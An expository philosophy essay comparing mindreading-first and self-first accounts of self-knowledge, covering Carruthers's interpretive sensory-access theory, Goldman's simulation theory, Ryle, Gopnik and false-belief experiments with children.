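# Mindreading-first and self-first accounts of self-knowledge

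## Two ways of relating self-knowledge to knowledge of other minds

People attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to themselves. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about how these two practices are related. Mindreading-first accounts hold that people know their own attitudes by applying to themselves the ability they use to understand others. Self-first accounts hold roughly the reverse, that understanding others depends on prior access to one's own mind.

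A woman typing out a quotation at her desk stops, gets up and says "I have decided to fetch a book." A colleague who sees her walk towards the shelves says "She has decided to fetch a book." Self-first and mindreading-first accounts disagree about whether these two remarks, which attribute the same decision to the same person, come from the same ability. The colleague has plainly worked out her decision from what she did and where she was heading. The woman does not seem to have worked anything out, and she didn't have to watch herself walk. A self-first theorist largely accepts this appearance, and adds that the colleague can make sense of her decision only because he has access to decisions of his own. A mindreading-first theorist thinks the appearance is misleading and that the woman has interpreted herself, too fast to notice, using more evidence than her colleague had, such as the words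 that ran through her head before she stood up.

### What the terms cover

Mindreading is the attribution of mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to other people. Many psychologists call it "theory of mind", but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* objects to that name because it seems to assume that the ability rests on a theory. Beliefs, desires and intentions are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a content. If one person believes that it is raining, another hopes so and a third fears so, they have different attitudes to the same content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), mindreading on the standard interpretation requires at least representing the attitude, representing its content, and understanding how attitudes are related. The colleague does all three when he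 sees a decision (the attitude) to fetch a book (the content) and connects it with the woman's wish to check her quotation.

Metacognition is the representation of one's own mental states, as when a student judges that she is unsure of an answer. Some psychologists use the word more broadly for any monitoring of one's own processing, whether or not the creature represents itself as being in a mental state. The difference matters in arguments about animals, because an animal might react to its own difficulty with a task without having any thought about its own mind.

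"Introspection" is the most confusing term. It suggests an inner eye, and some theories do describe something like one, but the philosopher Peter Carruthers, the best-known defender of the mindreading-first view, uses the word much more broadly. *How we know our own minds* (Carruthers 2009) defines introspection as any reliable way of learning one's own mental states that is not self-interpretation and that differs in kind from how one learns about others' mental states. Self-interpretation means inferring one's own mental states from one's behaviour, circumstances, imagery, inner speech and feelings. The definition excludes self-interpretation but doesn't specify how introspection works.

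An introspective process may still involve computation. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a simple monitoring mechanism as an account of how people know their own beliefs. If a person believes that the shop is shut, the mechanism copies the representation "the shop is shut" from her store of beliefs, places the copy inside the frame "I believe that ...", and returns the result to the store. She now believes that she believes that the shop is shut. None of these operations uses evidence about her actions or situation, so the process counts as introspection in Carruthers's sense. Showing that the brain does a lot of work before a person can report a belief therefore does not refute introspection, unless that work draws on the sort of evidence that people use to interpret one another.

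Privileged access means having a source of information about one's own states that an outside observer with the same public evidence lacks. It doesn't require introspection, so a mindreading-first theorist can accept it. If the woman infers her decision from inner speech that her colleague doesn't hear, she has private evidence but is still interpreting herself.

The disagreement is also narrow, mainly concerning attitudes such as judging, wanting and deciding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's observation that no one defends a complete symmetry between knowing oneself and knowing others; everyone allows some direct self-knowledge. Carruthers himself accepts that people can introspect what they see and visualize. Pains and visual images are therefore mostly not in dispute.

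### Theory-theory and simulation

A second, older dispute in this literature concerns how people read minds at all. The theory-theory holds that they use a body of mostly tacit knowledge about how minds work. This might include the principle that someone who wants an outcome, and believes that a certain action will bring it about, will decide on that action if nothing interferes. The colleague knows that the woman wants to check a quotation and that she believes the book is on the shelf, so he applies the principle and expects her to fetch the book. Theory-theorists disagree about where such knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, and several of her collaborators think that children build it as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and revising them when predictions fail. Others, including Carruthers, think much of it is innate.

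Simulation theorists answer that the colleague needs no such principle, because he has a decision-making system of his own. He imagines wanting to check a quotation and believing that the book is on the shelf. He feeds these imagined states into his decision-making system while keeping it disconnected from action. The system produces an imagined decision to fetch the book, which he attributes to her. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed this idea independently in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates the contrast with a comparison from Stich and Nichols. An engineer who wants to know how an aircraft will behave in certain weather can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory or build a model and run it. The mindreader who simulates is like the engineer who runs a model, except that he uses his own mind instead of building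 one. Few people now defend either view in a pure form. Alvin Goldman, whose version of simulation is the most fully developed, accepts that theory may help the mindreader choose which states to imagine.

Theory-theory partly lines up with mindreading-first accounts, and simulation theory with self-first accounts. Theory-theory descends from a 1956 essay by Wilfrid Sellars, who suggested that people's grasp of the mental comes from a shared folk theory and not from direct access to their inner lives. Most theory-theorists think that people apply the same theory to themselves. Goldman, a simulation theorist, gives introspection a central role.

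An account of how people read other minds does not settle whether self-knowledge or mindreading comes first. Nichols and Stich hold that people use a theory of mind to detect the states of others, but a separate monitor to detect their own. Gordon holds that people simulate others without relying on introspection. Suppose that Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. To find out whether Tom also believes that Fido enjoys watching television, Gordon's simulator imagines being Tom and asks a question about the world, namely whether Fido enjoys watching television. From Tom's point of view the answer is yes, so the simulator concludes that Tom believes it. The simulator never looks inward to see what he himself believes or pretends to believe. Evidence that people simulate therefore does not show that they begin with self-knowledge. Evidence that the simulator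 must first recognise his own simulated state for what it is would support the self-first view.

### Two false-belief tasks

Much of the evidence on all sides comes from two tasks for preschool children. Both involve false beliefs, because a child can predict what a character with a true belief will do just by reporting how things are. When the belief is false, reporting how things are gives the wrong answer.

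Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first of these, the unexpected transfer task, in 1983. In its best-known version, a child watches two puppets, Sally and Anne.

1. Sally puts a toy in one place, say a basket, and leaves the room.
2. While she is away, Anne moves the toy to another place, say a box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her toy.

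The correct answer is the basket, since Sally did not see the move. Most four- and five-year-olds give this answer, but most three-year-olds point to the box. The three-year-olds are not guessing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Theory of Mind* describes a shift from being consistently wrong to being consistently right, which is found worldwide and typically happens in the preschool years.

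The false-belief task requires more than an understanding of belief. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child must follow two characters through a story, appreciate that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the object was and where it is now. Even this is an easier version, which Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues simplified in 1985 for use with autistic children. A child may fail because of any of these demands, so failure alone is weak evidence that she lacks the idea of a false belief.

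The Sally-Anne task tests only how a child understands someone else's mind. The unexpected contents task also tests how the child understands their own, so it matters more to the dispute over self-knowledge. *Growing out of your own mind* (Sobel, 2023) describes a version with a crayon box.

1. The experimenter shows the child a closed crayon box. A child who is asked what is in it will naturally say crayons.
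2. The experimenter opens the box, and it turns out to hold birthday candles.
3. The self question follows: what did you think was in the box?
4. The other question concerns a person who has not seen inside: what will that person think is in it?

The right answer to both questions is "crayons". Many three-year-olds answer "candles" to both, and so misreport a belief they had held, and may have voiced, a minute or so earlier. Not every study asks both questions, and the early ones that did got conflicting results. Sobel notes that Perner and colleagues (1987) found children better at the question about themselves, while Gopnik and Janet Astington (1988) found them better at the question about another person.

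In *Acting and Planning on the Basis of a False Belief*, Atance and O'Neill gave three-year-olds a reason to act on the mistaken belief that a box held crayons. After saying "crayons", each child went to get some paper to draw on. The experimenters then revealed that the box held candles. They asked the children what they had first thought was in the box and why they had gone to get the paper. Children who could not recall their earlier belief also could not correctly explain why they had gone for the paper, even though they had just done it themselves.

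The self question asks about a belief that the child no longer holds, which limits what any result can prove. By the time the experimenter asks, a mechanism that detects present beliefs, such as the monitor that Nichols and Stich describe, would find only "there are candles in the box". To answer correctly, the child also needs memory, and probably the idea that a past belief can have been wrong. A child could therefore have good access to her current beliefs and still fail.

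### Four accounts

Carruthers sorts the possible views into four kinds by how they relate the ability to know one's own attitudes to the ability to know other people's.

- There are two mechanisms. One detects a person's own attitudes, another works out those of other people, and neither depends on the other. This is the view of Nichols and Stich.
- There is one mechanism with two modes of access. The same faculty produces judgements about oneself and about others, but it receives information about one's own attitudes through an inner channel and has to rely on perception for everybody else's.
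- Metacognition comes first. People can introspect their own attitudes and build mindreading on that ability, as when Goldman's simulator introspects a simulated state and then projects it onto the other person.
- Mindreading comes first. There is a single faculty, it has no inner channel for attitudes, and people learn their own by interpreting themselves. Carruthers defends this one.

Carruthers has to reject all of the first three accounts, not only the self-first one, because all three accept introspection for propositional attitudes. Only the last two accounts make one ability depend on the other. Proof that people introspect their decisions would therefore refute Carruthers without showing that Goldman is right, since two separate mechanisms, or one mechanism with two modes of access, would explain the finding equally well. The single-faculty accounts are also hard to tell apart, because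 both predict that damage to the faculty will harm knowledge of oneself and of others together. They differ over whether people have an inner channel to their own attitudes. The two-mechanism account allows either ability to fail while the other survives.

### Three senses of "first"

"First" and "prior" have at least three meanings in this literature, and writers slide between them.

One way to relate self-knowledge to knowledge of other minds is to ask which evolved first. Natural selection may have favoured ancestors who could predict one another, with knowledge of their own attitudes arising as a by-product. Or it may have first favoured creatures that could keep track of their own states, for instance to decide when they knew enough to act, and their descendants then put this ability to social use. The evidence comes largely from other animals. Carruthers argues that the data do not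 support the evolutionary predictions of the three accounts that include introspection. Some comparative psychologists have replied that he judges experiments on animal metacognition more harshly than experiments on animal mindreading.

In another sense, the ability that comes first is the one that appears earlier in childhood. Goldman says that children attribute mental states to themselves before they attribute them to others, while Gopnik says that the two abilities develop together. The order in which these abilities develop in children need not match the order in which they evolved.

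The third sense is the order of explanation, in which one ability comes first if we have to mention it to say how the other works. If knowing one's own decision simply is mindreading with oneself as the target, then mindreading explains self-knowledge, even if a child acquires both at the same time. Carruthers most needs mindreading to be first in this sense. He argues that data from childhood do not help to settle the matter, and this might be because each side can explain findings that seem to favour the other. If children turn out to be better at reporting their own beliefs than other people's, a mindreading-first theorist can say that they have more evidence about themselves. If the two abilities instead develop together, a believer in introspection can say that both tasks require the concept of a false belief, and that a child without that concept will fail both, however good her inner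 access. Goldman, by contrast, holds that self-attribution both comes earlier in childhood and provides the basis for attributing states to others, so evidence that children understand others first would count directly against his account.

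## Self-knowledge as mindreading turned on oneself

The idea that people find out about themselves in much the same way as they find out about others is older than both theory-theory and simulation theory. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) set it against what he called the official doctrine, which he traced mainly to Descartes. According to this doctrine, everyone has a public history of what happens to the body and a private history of what happens in the mind. People observe their own private history directly and cannot be mistaken about at least some of it, while others have to guess at it from their bodily movements. Ryle thought the doctrine made ordinary judgments about other people mysterious. Teachers, employers and friends judge people's motives and abilities every day, generally get them right, and know how to correct their mistakes, which they could hardly do if only the person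 being judged had access to the facts.

According to Ryle, we judge ourselves on the same kind of evidence we use to judge other people, though evidence about ourselves is better in some ways and worse in others. Suppose a teacher concludes that a pupil is lazy, ambitious and witty after following his work, noticing his excuses, listening to his conversation and comparing him with others. It would make no important difference if the teacher were that pupil. He would hear more of his own conversation, including the part he keeps to himself, and he would be present for every excuse. But he would find it harder to compare himself fairly with others, because he would be judging himself.

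Ryle's argument fits laziness well, since people do discover that they are lazy by noticing what they have put off. Knowing what one is doing at this moment looks harder to explain. Ryle says that such knowledge consists mostly in being prepared. A man whistling a tune is ready for the next bar and could say what he was whistling if asked, but he doesn't watch himself whistle. Someone listening to a lecture follows it in nearly the same way as the lecturer does, remembering how the sentence began and half expecting how it will end. The lecturer's words surprise the listener more often than they surprise the lecturer, which Ryle calls a difference of degree. He also holds that we eavesdrop on our silent monologues just as we do on our spoken words, and that we learn to do so by first joining in public discussion of what anybody says.

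Ryle also argued against introspection as philosophers then described it. To introspect while doing a sum, a person would have to attend both to the sum and to his own doing of it. Nobody can keep adding such acts of attention without limit, so there must always be some mental act that he cannot introspect. If he knows about that act in some other way, there is no clear reason to suppose that he ever needs introspection. This argument works fairly well against an inner eye, but it has little force against the monitor that Nichols and Stich proposed, which copies a belief into the frame "I believe that ..." without anybody attending to anything. Arguing against that proposal requires evidence about how the mind works, which Ryle didn't set out to supply. He said that his book gave no new information about minds and only sorted out concepts that people already use.

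### Gopnik's illusion of expertise

In *How we know our minds*, Gopnik (1993) reached a similar position from the mistakes three-year-olds make about their own recent mental states and other people's. She concluded that children acquire a theory of mind and apply it to everyone, including themselves. She held that adults still do this, so their knowledge of all their own attitudes rests on theory.

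Adults do not feel as if they are applying a theory to themselves. Gopnik compares this to expertise, which can make an inference feel like perception. A beginner at chess works out piece by piece that the bishop is in danger, whereas a strong player seems simply to see it. The strong player still relies on knowledge of the game, but she has used it so often that she is aware only of the conclusion. Everyone has had years of practice at interpreting themselves, so they might reach the conclusion "I want to go home" in the same way.

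If Gopnik is right about expertise, the feeling of directness is not much evidence for introspection, because people would have it whether or not they inferred their attitudes. This helps the mindreading-first side, though it doesn't show that people do infer their attitudes. The comparison with expertise is also weak in one respect, because a chess player who sees that her bishop is in danger can point to the rook that threatens it, while someone who knows that she wants to go home often can't point to any evidence that she does.

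This weakness leads to the standard objection. Suppose a woman sits with her eyes closed, thinking about lunch, and then wonders whether she locked the car. She knows that her thoughts have changed, though she has not moved and nothing in the room is different. An observer with a flawless theory of mind could not have told when her thoughts changed or what she turned to next. If self-knowledge came from applying the same theory to her own behaviour and circumstances, she ought to be as ignorant as the observer. A review of Carruthers's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar point against Ryle, that a man may need to look at his past conduct to learn that he is vain, but not to learn that he is thinking about the weather.

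Given this, Gopnik can be right only if the woman has evidence that the observer lacks. Ryle had already mentioned one kind, silent speech, and Carruthers built a theory around it.

### The interpretive sensory-access theory

In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, Carruthers briefly states what he calls the interpretive sensory-access theory, which he defends at length in his 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind*. The theory combines the idea of a single mindreading faculty with the claim that this faculty receives only sensory information, in a broad sense that includes mental images and inner speech. The faculty therefore has to rely on interpretation to identify any attitude, whether one's own or someone else's.

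The mechanism borrows from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s. According to that account, the brain makes some information available to many specialised systems at once, which Baars compared to a broadcast. Carruthers's version goes like this:

1. Perceptual systems represent the person's surroundings and body. Attention selects some of these representations, and the brain broadcasts them to the systems that form beliefs, lay down memories, generate emotions and make decisions.
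2. Imagery and inner speech travel by the same route. When someone pictures a street or silently says a sentence, the brain produces something like a perception of that street or sentence and broadcasts it too.
3. The mindreading system is one of the receivers. It could not do its ordinary job otherwise, since nobody can work out what a smile means without a representation of the smile.
4. Because it receives these representations and has concepts such as seeing and hearing, it can attribute perceptions and images to the person directly. From a visual representation of someone smiling, it can produce the judgement "I am seeing someone smile".
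5. The belief-forming and decision-making systems produce results of their own, such as the belief that the smiling man is pleased or the decision to greet him. The brain doesn't broadcast these results, and the mindreading system has no other access to them. It has to infer them from whatever perceptions, images and words were broadcast, together with what it can gather about the person's behaviour, situation and recent mental life.

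Nearly everything distinctive in the theory depends on the last step. An opponent can accept that the brain broadcasts images and sentences and that people use them as clues to their own attitudes, and still think that the mindreading system, or some other mechanism, also detects beliefs and decisions as they occur. Carruthers therefore needs a reason to deny that such detection happens, and his main one comes from experiments in which people sincerely report thoughts they probably never had.

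The woman with her eyes closed is no longer much of a problem. She may have pictured the car park or heard herself silently say "Did I lock it?", and the observer had access to neither. She still has to interpret this private evidence. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that it is therefore a slight exaggeration to say that we know our own minds in the same way as other people's, since nobody else can hear our inner speech. The reviewer doesn't think this undermines the basic account, because inner speech is evidence of what a person thinks for roughly the same reasons as speech out loud.

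### The man in the living room

The woman in the earlier example had stood up from her desk before she said that she had decided to fetch a book. Now take a man who is still sitting in his living room when he becomes aware of deciding to fetch a book from his study. If Carruthers is right, the man's decision-making system may have settled the matter, but his mindreading system cannot detect that it has. It can use cues such as these:

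- Inner speech. The words "it'll be in the study" have just gone through his head.
- Visual imagery. He has pictured the spine of the book on its shelf, or the way across the hall.
- Feeling. He notices a tug of wanting. Carruthers allows that people have direct access to current feelings of wanting or liking.
- Attention and posture. He has stopped following the television, glanced at the door and begun to lean forward.
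- Circumstances. A friend has just disputed a quotation, and the book would settle the argument.
- Recent mental life. He remembers wondering a minute ago how the quotation went.

None of these cues is enough alone. "It'll be in the study" could be an idle recollection, and a person can picture a book without meaning to fetch it. Together, the obvious interpretation is that the man has decided to get the book. His mindreading system reaches this interpretation quickly and unconsciously, so he notices only the thought that he has decided. His friend on the sofa can use only the dispute and the glance at the door, and might make the same guess a little later and with less confidence.

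Suppose the words in the man's head were "I'll go and get it." Carruthers denies that this sentence is the decision, or that the man knows of his decision simply by hearing it. The man has to understand a sentence in inner speech as he would one from someone else, and this one could express a firm decision, a vague plan or a prediction. A decision is also supposed to settle what one will do, but the sentence settles nothing until some further process treats it as a commitment and gets him out of the chair. Carruthers can therefore accept that slow, reflective thinking contains events that people introspect while denying that any of those events are attitudes. For the same reasons, he concludes that there are hardly any kinds of conscious attitude, and no conscious agency.

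One could resist this conclusion by broadening what counts as a decision. Saying "I promise" to someone makes a promise, but only if the speaker and hearer treat the words in the right way. Perhaps saying "I'll go and get it" to oneself can likewise make a decision, if it normally leads to action. The man would then have introspective access to at least part of his decision. Whether he does seems to depend partly on what the word "decision" should cover, and experiments are unlikely to settle that.

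The theory also has to deal with people who report no relevant words or images. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed a method in which volunteers carry a device that beeps at random moments and describe what they were experiencing just before the beep. Some say they were thinking something definite without any words, pictures or other symbols, which Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking. If these people know such thoughts directly, Carruthers is wrong. But a shopper who was standing before two brands of cereal, and says she was wordlessly wondering which to buy, may be reporting just what a bystander would have guessed. The reports are a bigger problem for the theory when the thought has nothing to do with the person's surroundings. Hurlburt (2009), in *Unsymbolized Thinking, Sensory Awareness, and Mindreading*, argues that even these reports don't threaten the mindreading-first view,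 because such thinking may have sensory aspects that are not symbols. This is a notable concession, since his own data seemed to raise the problem, but it leaves open how people could work out exactly what they were thinking from a vague sensory aspect.

A philosopher who replied to Carruthers's essay raised a different difficulty. Suppose I hear myself say in inner speech that university fees should not rise, and infer that I believe it. The inference seems to be justified only if I have reason to think that my inner speech usually matches my beliefs. How could I have checked that, unless I had some other way of knowing what I believed? The same question seems less worrying when it is about other people. We take sincere speech as a guide to their beliefs, which we have never inspected directly, because assuming that their speech matches their beliefs lets us predict what they will do. A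 mindreading-first theorist can say that the assumption is justified in the same way when we apply it to ourselves, or that it is innate and reliable, and that knowledge requires no more. Someone who thinks that justification must always be available to the believer will find this less satisfying.

### Why self-knowledge seems direct

Carruthers's explanation of the feeling of directness is more specific than Gopnik's. He proposes that the mindreading system works with a simplified model of minds, which includes two rules of inference:

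- If someone thinks that they are in a certain mental state, then they are in it.
- If someone thinks that they are not in a certain mental state, then they are not in it.

These rules save time in dealing with other people. When a guest says that she would like some tea, her host moves from "she thinks she wants tea" to "she wants tea" without considering whether she has misread her own desires. But when a person applies the rules to themselves, the rules make no allowance for error or ignorance. If the man in the living room asks himself whether he might be wrong about having decided to fetch the book, he moves from "I think I have decided" to "I have decided", and the question seems odd.

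The rules would also explain why nobody notices themselves interpreting their own inner speech. A listener usually understands another person's remark at once. Carruthers suggests that when the remark is ambiguous, the speaker might be lying, or a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, the mindreading system signals for slower and more careful thought, and the listener becomes aware of trying to work out what the speaker meant. The signal rarely comes when people interpret their own speech, because the system's model of the mind treats the first interpretation as final.

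Carruthers considers the simpler explanation that people believe they have direct access to their thoughts because they do, just as everyone believes water is wet because it is and they have plenty of evidence for it. He replies that the evidence about self-knowledge is only that people's reports about their attitudes usually fit their behaviour. This supports the belief that the reports are generally reliable, but not the belief that mistakes are impossible, which he finds in Aristotle, Augustine, Descartes and Locke.

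The reply is reasonable, but a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds a gap in it. Carruthers's two rules explain why people are tempted to think they cannot be wrong about their own minds. The rules don't obviously explain why people would think they know their minds without interpretation, and the reviewer doubts that ordinary people have any opinion about that. Seeing that an apple is red need not involve interpretation in Carruthers's sense, yet people sometimes misjudge colours. Conversely, a person could interpret herself all day and almost always be right. The title *The Opacity of Mind* is therefore slightly misleading, because the theory allows self-knowledge to be very good. Carruthers adds only that having more evidence about oneself doesn't guarantee better conclusions, just as extra information can sometimes mislead a detective.

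### The evolutionary argument

Carruthers gives a partly evolutionary explanation of why human minds would lack an inner channel to their own beliefs and decisions. Human ancestors lived in groups, where those who could tell what others knew and wanted were better placed to compete with them, cooperate with them and learn from them. Natural selection would therefore have favoured mindreading. A mindreading system needs information about faces, movements and speech, so it needs the broadcast of perception. It doesn't need direct access to its owner's decisions, because that wouldn't provide information about anyone else's. Once the system existed, people could also apply it to themselves with few additional resources, and knowledge of their own attitudes came as a by-product.

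To evolve, a separate mechanism for detecting one's own attitudes would have needed some benefit, most likely better control over thinking, for instance by noticing a mistake in one's reasoning. Carruthers argues that if selection had built a mechanism for this purpose, people should be good at monitoring their own minds, and some animals might be able to monitor theirs without being able to read others'. He thinks the evidence goes against both predictions. For humans, he cites research by the psychologist Asher Koriat and others on how people judge whether they will remember something they are studying. People seem to rely on cues, such as how easily the item comes to mind, rather than directly detecting how well they have learned it.

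This is suggestive, but predicting one's future memory is a different task from knowing what one has just decided, and people might rely on cues only for the first. The argument also assumes that an inner channel would have needed so many resources that it could evolve only if it brought a substantial benefit. Nichols and Stich's monitor is so simple that a modest advantage, such as being able to tell a hunting partner what one intends to do, might have been enough. The evolutionary argument gives us reason to expect a mindreading system directed at other people, but much weaker reason to think that we have no inner channel as well.

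### Whether sensations are an exception

Mindreading-first theorists disagree about the fourth step of Carruthers's mechanism, which lets people know directly what they see, hear and imagine. Pereplyotchik (2009), in *Global broadcasting and self-interpretation*, denies that global workspace theory implies such direct knowledge. Following Sellars, Pereplyotchik holds that people always apply a folk theory of the mind when they ascribe mental states to themselves, including sensory states, and so are always interpreting themselves. Langland-Hassan (2009), in *Metacognition without introspection*, similarly argues that the architecture Carruthers describes for reading other minds can explain all self-knowledge without any special introspective access.

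Suppose that a woman is looking at a tomato. Vision informs her that there is a red tomato in front of her, but this information is about the tomato, not about her or her mind. How does she get from there to "I see a red tomato"? A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that she might have learned that the tomato was there by feeling it in her hand, in which case the conclusion would be false. Carruthers answers that the content itself differs, because a visual representation of a tomato has features that touch doesn't supply, and the mindreading system can recognise from them that she is seeing it.

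A Sellarsian can reply that recognising something as a case of seeing is already interpretation, because it means applying a concept from folk psychology. The two sides disagree partly because they use "interpretation" in different senses. In Carruthers's sense, the woman's judgement about the tomato isn't interpretive, since she needs only the visual content and draws on nothing about her behaviour or circumstances. But her judgement probably is interpretive if interpretation means applying a theory of mind to evidence of any kind.

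They also disagree, more substantially, about how far errors about oneself could extend. If people identify their own sensory states using a theory, then a bad theory or misleading evidence could make them wrong about whether they are seeing or imagining something, much as it could make them wrong about their motives. Carruthers's version gives no reason to expect such mistakes about experience, so he can treat images and inner speech as a secure starting point for interpreting everything else. Pereplyotchik can't, but this may matter less than it seems. A detective can reason from a footprint without first reflecting that she sees a footprint, and the mindreading system could presumably use an image as evidence before anyone had identified it as an image.

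The exemption also gives defenders of introspection an argument against Carruthers. Lurz (2009), in *Feigning introspective blindness for thought*, argues that Carruthers's reasons for allowing introspective access to perceptions apply equally to thoughts. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses an example from the psychologists Ori Friedman and Adam Petrashek. If you know that Louise is an expert in British history, you will assume she knows that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, and to assume this you have to draw on your own belief about the date. So the mindreading system must have access to your beliefs as well as your perceptions. If access is enough for you to attribute perceptions to yourself, it would seem to be enough for beliefs too.

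The reviewer replies that "access to a belief" is ambiguous. The mindreading system needs information about when the battle took place, but it doesn't need the information that you believe it took place then. This answers the objection as Friedman and Petrashek stated it, but it also weakens Carruthers's position on perception, because the same distinction applies there. To interpret a smile, the mindreading system needs the information that someone is smiling, and it could have that without any information about what you see. Carruthers's third step therefore doesn't establish the fourth by itself.

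People might also learn what they believe from information about the world. Asked whether you believe that whales are mammals, you can consider whether whales are mammals and, if the answer is yes, conclude that you believe it. Carruthers accepts an account of this sort for perception but rejects it for belief. He argues that if the answer comes as a sentence in inner speech, you still have to interpret the sentence. If it comes as a silent judgement, something must detect the judgement, and that would be an inner sense. The reviewer replies that nothing has to detect it. Someone who hears the kettle whistle and concludes that the water is boiling does not first have to notice that she believes the kettle is whistling. Similarly, a person could go from "whales are mammals" to "I believe that whales are mammals" without having detected a judgement.

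This reply looks right, and it means that Carruthers has not ruled out every alternative to self-interpretation for beliefs. It helps less with decisions. The man in the living room can't find out whether he has decided to fetch the book just by considering whether it is in the study, or even whether fetching it would be a good idea, since he might think it a good idea and still stay where he is.

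## Simulation accounts that begin with one's own mind

Goldman has a simpler explanation than Carruthers of how the man in the living room knows that he has decided to fetch the book. He thinks the man can introspect the decision. Goldman also thinks that people rely on introspection when they work out what somebody else has decided, a view he defends most fully in his 2006 book *Simulating Minds*.

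To illustrate simulation, Goldman borrowed a story from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport to catch different flights that are due to leave at the same time. Because of heavy traffic, they arrive half an hour after the scheduled departure. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time, while Mr Tees learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Which of them is more upset?

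Most people say that Mr Tees is more upset. Both men wanted to catch a plane and both failed, so the rule that people are upset when they don't get what they want does not explain the difference. A theory-theorist has to suppose that people also know some principle about near misses. Goldman can say that people imagine missing a plane by five minutes, then by thirty, and find the nearer miss more annoying.

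### From pretending to attributing

Suppose that a clerk at the airline desk has just told Mr Tees the news and wonders how he feels. On Goldman's account, she finds out like this:

1. She imagines being in his situation. She pretends to want to catch the flight and to believe that it left five minutes ago.
2. She feeds these pretend states into the processes that would produce her own reaction if she really had missed a plane. The processes run off-line, so she doesn't start complaining to anyone, but they do produce a state that resembles annoyance.
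3. She introspects this state and classifies it as annoyance.
4. She judges that Mr Tees is annoyed.

To predict what he will do next, she runs her decision-making system in the same way, and it might produce a pretend decision to demand a seat on the next flight.

The account is self-first because the clerk has to classify her own state by introspection. She can run her emotional processes without knowing anything about them, but unless she recognises what they have produced, she will feel a twinge of annoyance without forming any judgement about Mr Tees. Goldman counts only the final judgement as mindreading, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the simulation and the introspection as causes of it. Self-knowledge may also come in earlier. Michael's *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* points out that Goldman thinks the clerk needs mental concepts to set up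 the simulation, because she has to attribute certain beliefs and desires to Mr Tees before she can pretend to share them.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that such a process would be theorizing under another name. If I imagine that I am a suspension bridge in a high wind, what I imagine depends on what I know about bridges, and he saw no reason why imagining that I am Mr Tees should be different. Goldman replied that the clerk is much more like Mr Tees than like a bridge. If she starts in states similar to his and goes through the same kind of process, she will end up in a similar state, whether or not she knows how the process works.

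Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, adds that this reply works better on one understanding of what the clerk imagines. She might entertain a hypothesis about herself, "I want to catch this flight", and infer "I am annoyed". A tacit psychological theory would license the same inference, so it would be hard to say that she was simulating and not theorizing. Or she might adopt the desire in imagination, in which case her thoughts are about the flight and not about anyone's mind. Davies recommends that simulation theorists take this second option, which keeps simulation distinct from theory. But the clerk can then reach her pretend annoyance without representing her own mind, so Goldman's claim that self-knowledge comes first depends even more on the introspective step.

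There is good evidence that something like simulation happens, at least with emotions. Goldman and Chandra Sripada reviewed cases of people who have trouble both experiencing an emotion and recognising it on other people's faces. Huntington's disease, for instance, can damage the mechanism for disgust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, patients then have difficulty recognising disgust in a face, although they can still see faces well enough and still know what disgust is. A pure theory-theory can't easily explain this, since the patients still have the relevant knowledge. But the same patients can recognise disgust from visual cues other than faces, so people seem to have another method too. These cases also don't show that anyone introspects. A faint feeling of disgust might help an observer judge that the other person is disgusted, even if she hasn't first identified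 the feeling as her own.

### From feelings to a neural code

Simulation cannot explain how the clerk recognises her pretend annoyance. If she had to simulate to classify it, she would then have to classify the result of that simulation, and so on. In *The Case for Simulation Theory*, Goldman and Shanton accept that simulation is an implausible account of how people classify their own current conscious states, such as soreness in the throat, and that such states need separate treatment. Goldman had concluded in 1989 that if simulation theory is right, people's grasp of mental concepts must come mainly from their own case. He therefore needed a theory of introspection, and he has proposed two.

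In 1993 Goldman suggested that people recognise their mental states by how they feel. Most people find this natural for a headache, but Goldman extended it to attitudes such as belief. The idea was attractive partly because the main rival account defines a state by its causes and effects. On that account, a belief that the plane has gone is roughly a state that tends to be caused by seeing an empty gate and that leads people to stop running. A feeling is immediately available to introspection, but it is hard to see how anyone could instantly detect all those causes and effects by looking inward.

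The difficulty is that many attitudes don't seem to feel like anything. Mr Crane has believed for years that Paris is in France and can report this belief at once, but he has no obvious feeling by which to identify it. If he notices anything, it is probably a mental picture of a map or the words "Paris is in France", and he could have those while merely supposing that Paris is in France. It is also unclear whether believing a flight has gone feels different from suspecting it, if one ignores any accompanying gloom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits criticism from Carruthers and from Nichols and Stich with leading Goldman to reconsider how far people could identify their attitudes by feelings.

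In *Simulating Minds*, Goldman proposed that introspection responds to neural properties. On his account, the brain has an innate code for classifying its own states. A mechanism takes the neural properties of a current state as input and produces a label in this code, somewhat as the visual system takes a pattern of light and produces a representation of a cup. The person doesn't need to know anything about neurons or feel anything distinctive. The label specifies only the kind of state. The content, for instance that the flight has gone, has to come from the state itself, and Goldman thinks the mind reuses that content in the thought about that state.

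Giving every attitude its own label would require a very large code, so Goldman suggests that labels combine settings on a few scales. Michael describes three, which are how certain the person is, how positive or negative the state is, and what bodily feelings go with it. Hope, for example, combines a positive setting with considerable uncertainty, while despair combines a negative setting with near certainty. The clerk's pretend annoyance might be a negative state with near certainty that the plane has gone and some bodily tension. When she imagines being Mr Crane, the same settings are weaker.

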